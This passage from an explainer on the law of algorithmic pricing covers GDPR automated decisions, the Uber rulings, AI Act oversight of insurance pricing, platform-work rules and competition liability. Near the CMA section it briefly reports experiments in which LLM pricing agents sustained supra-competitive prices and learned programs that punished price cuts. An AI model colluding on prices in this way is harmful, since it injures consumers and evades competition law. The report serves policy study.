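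The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

Most prices fall outside these rules, because a price that is the same for everybody is not a decision about any one person. The rules can cover prices based on personal data, and the 2018 guidelines give the example of a price so high that it effectively shuts a person out of a product or service.

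The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to ride-hailing in three rulings on 4 April 2023. One concerned four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, a note by the law firm BDK Advokati, records that Uber called the closures final and that three of the drivers got no details of the allegations. Uber maintained that members of its risk team had made the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how qualified the staff were, and WageIndicator's *April 2023* notes that there had been no personal contact with the drivers.

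Another ruling concerned six British drivers who asked how Uber's "upfront pricing", which fixes a fare before the trip, used their data. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands*, the court treated calculating prices, assigning rides and scoring drivers for fraud as automated decision-making, and ordered Uber to explain how its pay and pricing system used drivers' data and profiles. The third ruling went against Uber's rival Ola on similar grounds.

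Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court refused to let trade secrets justify withholding information relevant to explaining these decisions. In October 2023 it ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the ruling on closed accounts, plus €4,000 for each further day. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice left more room for secrecy, ruling that a company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's.

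In December 2023 the Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Schufa, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The same reasoning could apply to a personal price that a vendor's software recommends and a salesperson nearly always accepts. The Court set no percentage for "strongly", so a firm that claimed its staff decide independently would need evidence that they sometimes reject the recommended price, and the planted-price test would provide some.

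### The AI Act and insurance premiums

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed description of human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The overseer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

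Very few pricing systems are high-risk under the Act. Its Annex III mentions pricing only in point 5(c), which covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The annex does not list software that prices hotel rooms, fuel, groceries, apartments, or car or home insurance.

These duties also start later than planned, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. They now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

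The boundary of point 5(c) is still in dispute. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines that discuss several kinds of insurance (Lehtmets, 2026). PensionsEurope (2026), which represents pension funds, objected in July to a passage that included personal pensions, because the Act's text doesn't mention them. William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* explains that under the draft, a system that prices life or health insurance would stay high-risk even if it can also detect fraud, unless the fraud detection is really a separate system.

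From December 2027, a health insurer will need people who can reverse a premium that its model has calculated, but they won't have to approve each quote. Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the way the firm uses it. An insurer that issues thousands of quotes a day could reasonably rely on rules for flagging exceptions, sample checks and a procedure for stopping the system. Having staff approve every quote in ten seconds would be oversight in name, but it would encourage the automation bias that the Act warns about.

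### Pay on work platforms

The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, covers systems that affect the earnings of platform workers such as drivers and couriers, "including the pricing of individual assignments". It applies to systems that "take or support" decisions, so a platform cannot avoid it by having an employee approve the system's output, as it might hope to do with Article 22 of the GDPR.

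Under the directive, platforms must tell workers which main parameters these systems use and how much weight each carries. Workers can demand an explanation of a decision and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Only a human may close or suspend an account. The system may still set the pay for each job, so people mostly get involved when a worker complains. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the decisions affect workers, with the participation of workers' representatives.

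The directive's rules on overseers go further than those of the GDPR or the AI Act. Platforms must employ enough people for the task, which gives overseers time to review the system's decisions. Overseers must also have the competence, training and authority to override the system. The directive protects them from dismissal and other punishment for doing so, which removes one of the strongest reasons not to intervene.

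These rules bind platforms only once member states write the directive into national law, which they must do by 2 December 2026 (Ius Laboris, *EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026). In August, Szabová described progress across the EU as slow and reported that the main Czech provisions should apply from January 2027 (*Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, 2026). Germany had published no draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). On 25 September the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the government for a bill.

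### Who answers for an algorithm's prices

Under EU and UK competition law, a firm's liability for illegal pricing does not depend on whether a person approved the price. The European Commission wrote in its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors that an algorithm remains under a firm's control, as an employee or an outside consultant does, and that the firm is liable for illegal pricing even if the algorithm determined the price. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority included the same rule in the *Horizontal Guidance* it issued two months later.

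The Commission's guidelines also distinguish between a firm's own pricing software and a tool it shares with competitors. A shop may use its own software to monitor competitors' prices and respond to them. If it enters a rule such as "match this competitor's price minus 5%" into a shared tool, the rule is likely to fall under competition law's prohibitions, even if nobody agreed to align prices.

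Overriding a pricing system's default can be evidence that a firm did not join an anticompetitive arrangement. Travel agencies in Lithuania sold holidays through a shared booking system called Eturas. In August 2011 its administrator sent them a message announcing a 3% cap on online discounts and changed the software accordingly. Agencies could still give bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. The Court of Justice held in 2016 that sending the message did not prove that an agency had read it. But an agency that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the arrangement unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the matter or produced other evidence to rebut the presumption, such as regularly giving discounts above the cap.

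In Britain, the people responsible for a pricing rule can be personally penalised for it. Two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. In 2016 the CMA fined one of them, and its managing director was disqualified from running any UK company for five years, according to the CMA's *Pricing algorithms and competition law* (2024). The director was held responsible for a strategic setting, regardless of whether anybody at the firm looked at individual poster prices.

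Article 101 of the EU treaty, which bans cartels, requires an agreement or at least some contact between firms that replaces competition with cooperation. According to a paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, tacit collusion falls outside Article 101, although it may sometimes count as abuse of a collective dominant position under Article 102. If two separately owned programs taught themselves to punish price cuts, as those of Calvano and colleagues appeared to, both owners would be responsible for their programs' prices, but the prices alone might not break any rule.

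The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) points out that the UK authority can remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing that firms reached any understanding. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has had a comparable power since 2023, which it can use after a sector-wide inquiry. These powers address the market outcome, so they do not depend on finding a person who meant to collude.

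The CMA also advises firms not to let competitors' confidential information influence their prices, even if the firms never see it, and says they may need to audit a vendor's data and methods. For language models, it suggests testing how prices respond to prompt wording and adding explicit instructions against collusion. The testing is sound advice, but the experiments described earlier give less support to the instructions. A warning left most pairs of DeepSeek agents above the competitive price, and a plain ban pushed other agents almost down to cost.

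The authority also encourages insiders to report cartels by offering rewards of up to £250,000 for information. Its leniency policy now covers firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Fines can reach 10% of a firm's turnover.

Mondaq's *CMA focus on agentic AI and impact on consumers* explains that under separate consumer law guidance, also from March 2026, a business is responsible for an AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The law firm Bristows applies this to competition law, concluding that businesses should set clear boundaries for the agent, monitor its output and step in quickly when it risks distorting competition.

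Enforcement is at an early stage. On 2 March 2026, the CMA opened a case about hotels suspected of sharing information through software. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes it as the authority's first substantial action of this kind. According to Perkins Coie's *Recent algorithmic pricing developments*, the European Commission has announced that it has several algorithmic-pricing investigations under way.

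Germany's main decision so far concerns who may set price limits. Amazon checked the prices of independent sellers on its marketplace and could remove offers that its systems flagged as too high or show them less prominently. The Bundeskartellamt prohibited this practice on 5 February 2026 (Wolters Kluwer, *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025*). A marketplace's check can catch a runaway price, but Amazon also sells on its own marketplace, so its limits constrained its competitors. In an interview published in August, the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, named online pricing as one of the areas he is watching (Crofts (2026), *Inside Mundt's mission to keep Germany on top of competition challenges*).

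### Named people in insurance

General competition law holds the firm responsible and lets it assign duties internally, but some sectors have rules that specify a role. The trading rules described earlier require a named person to approve an order that the controls have blocked, and insurance has similar rules for prices.

Under Solvency II, the EU's main insurance law, every insurer must have an actuarial function, the staff who assess its risks and reserves. They must give the board an opinion on the insurer's underwriting policy, including whether premiums will cover future claims and expenses. These specialists judge prices as a whole rather than approving individual quotes, and they have access to the data and a legal duty to report what they find. However, they mainly check whether premiums are high enough, so their review does little to help customers who pay too much.

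British car and home insurers used to offer cheap first-year policies and raise the price at each renewal, often using models to predict who would not shop around. Since January 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has barred them from charging a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Its rules also required a senior manager to confirm formally each year that the firm complied. Under a separate regime, the FCA can penalise a senior manager personally for a breach in their area if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

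A senior manager does not need to understand the pricing model to attest that renewing customers are charged no more than equivalent new customers. The firm can check this by giving the model the same customer twice, once as new and once as renewing, and comparing the two prices. The check works for a three-term formula or a neural network with millions of parameters, and it takes little enough computation to run on every renewal. An attestation that prices are "fair" would be far harder to verify, so a manager's signature on it would provide much less assurance.

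### Approval as a way to shift blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents with automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame when a machine fails, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Price approval can easily put reviewers in this position. In the example of 45 reviewers, each one approves 36 wrong prices a week while working as the firm asked. If a newspaper reports one of those prices, the log contains the reviewer's name but may not contain the names of the people who chose the model, the goal and the ten-second review time.

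Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, made a related argument in 2022 after reviewing 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and argued that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable. A pricing vendor can use human oversight in the same way when it answers complaints by pointing out that the customer's staff could always have said no.

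The objection is strong against human approval at scale, but weaker against human responsibility in general. Under EU and UK competition law, a reviewer's signature does not move liability away from the firm, and in the posters case the managing director also faced personal consequences. The Dutch court likewise gave Uber no credit for staff who could not show that they had really decided anything. Green wanted institutions to produce evidence that their staff can do the oversight asked of them before relying on it, and did not propose removing people. A firm can produce that evidence by testing its reviewers with planted prices.

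The law offers less protection inside the firm. Outside platform work, few rules prevent an employer from disciplining the employee who approved a price. A firm that wants honest reviewers can record who chose the settings behind each price as well as who approved it. It can also decline to punish a reviewer for an error that its own tests suggest most of her colleagues would have missed.
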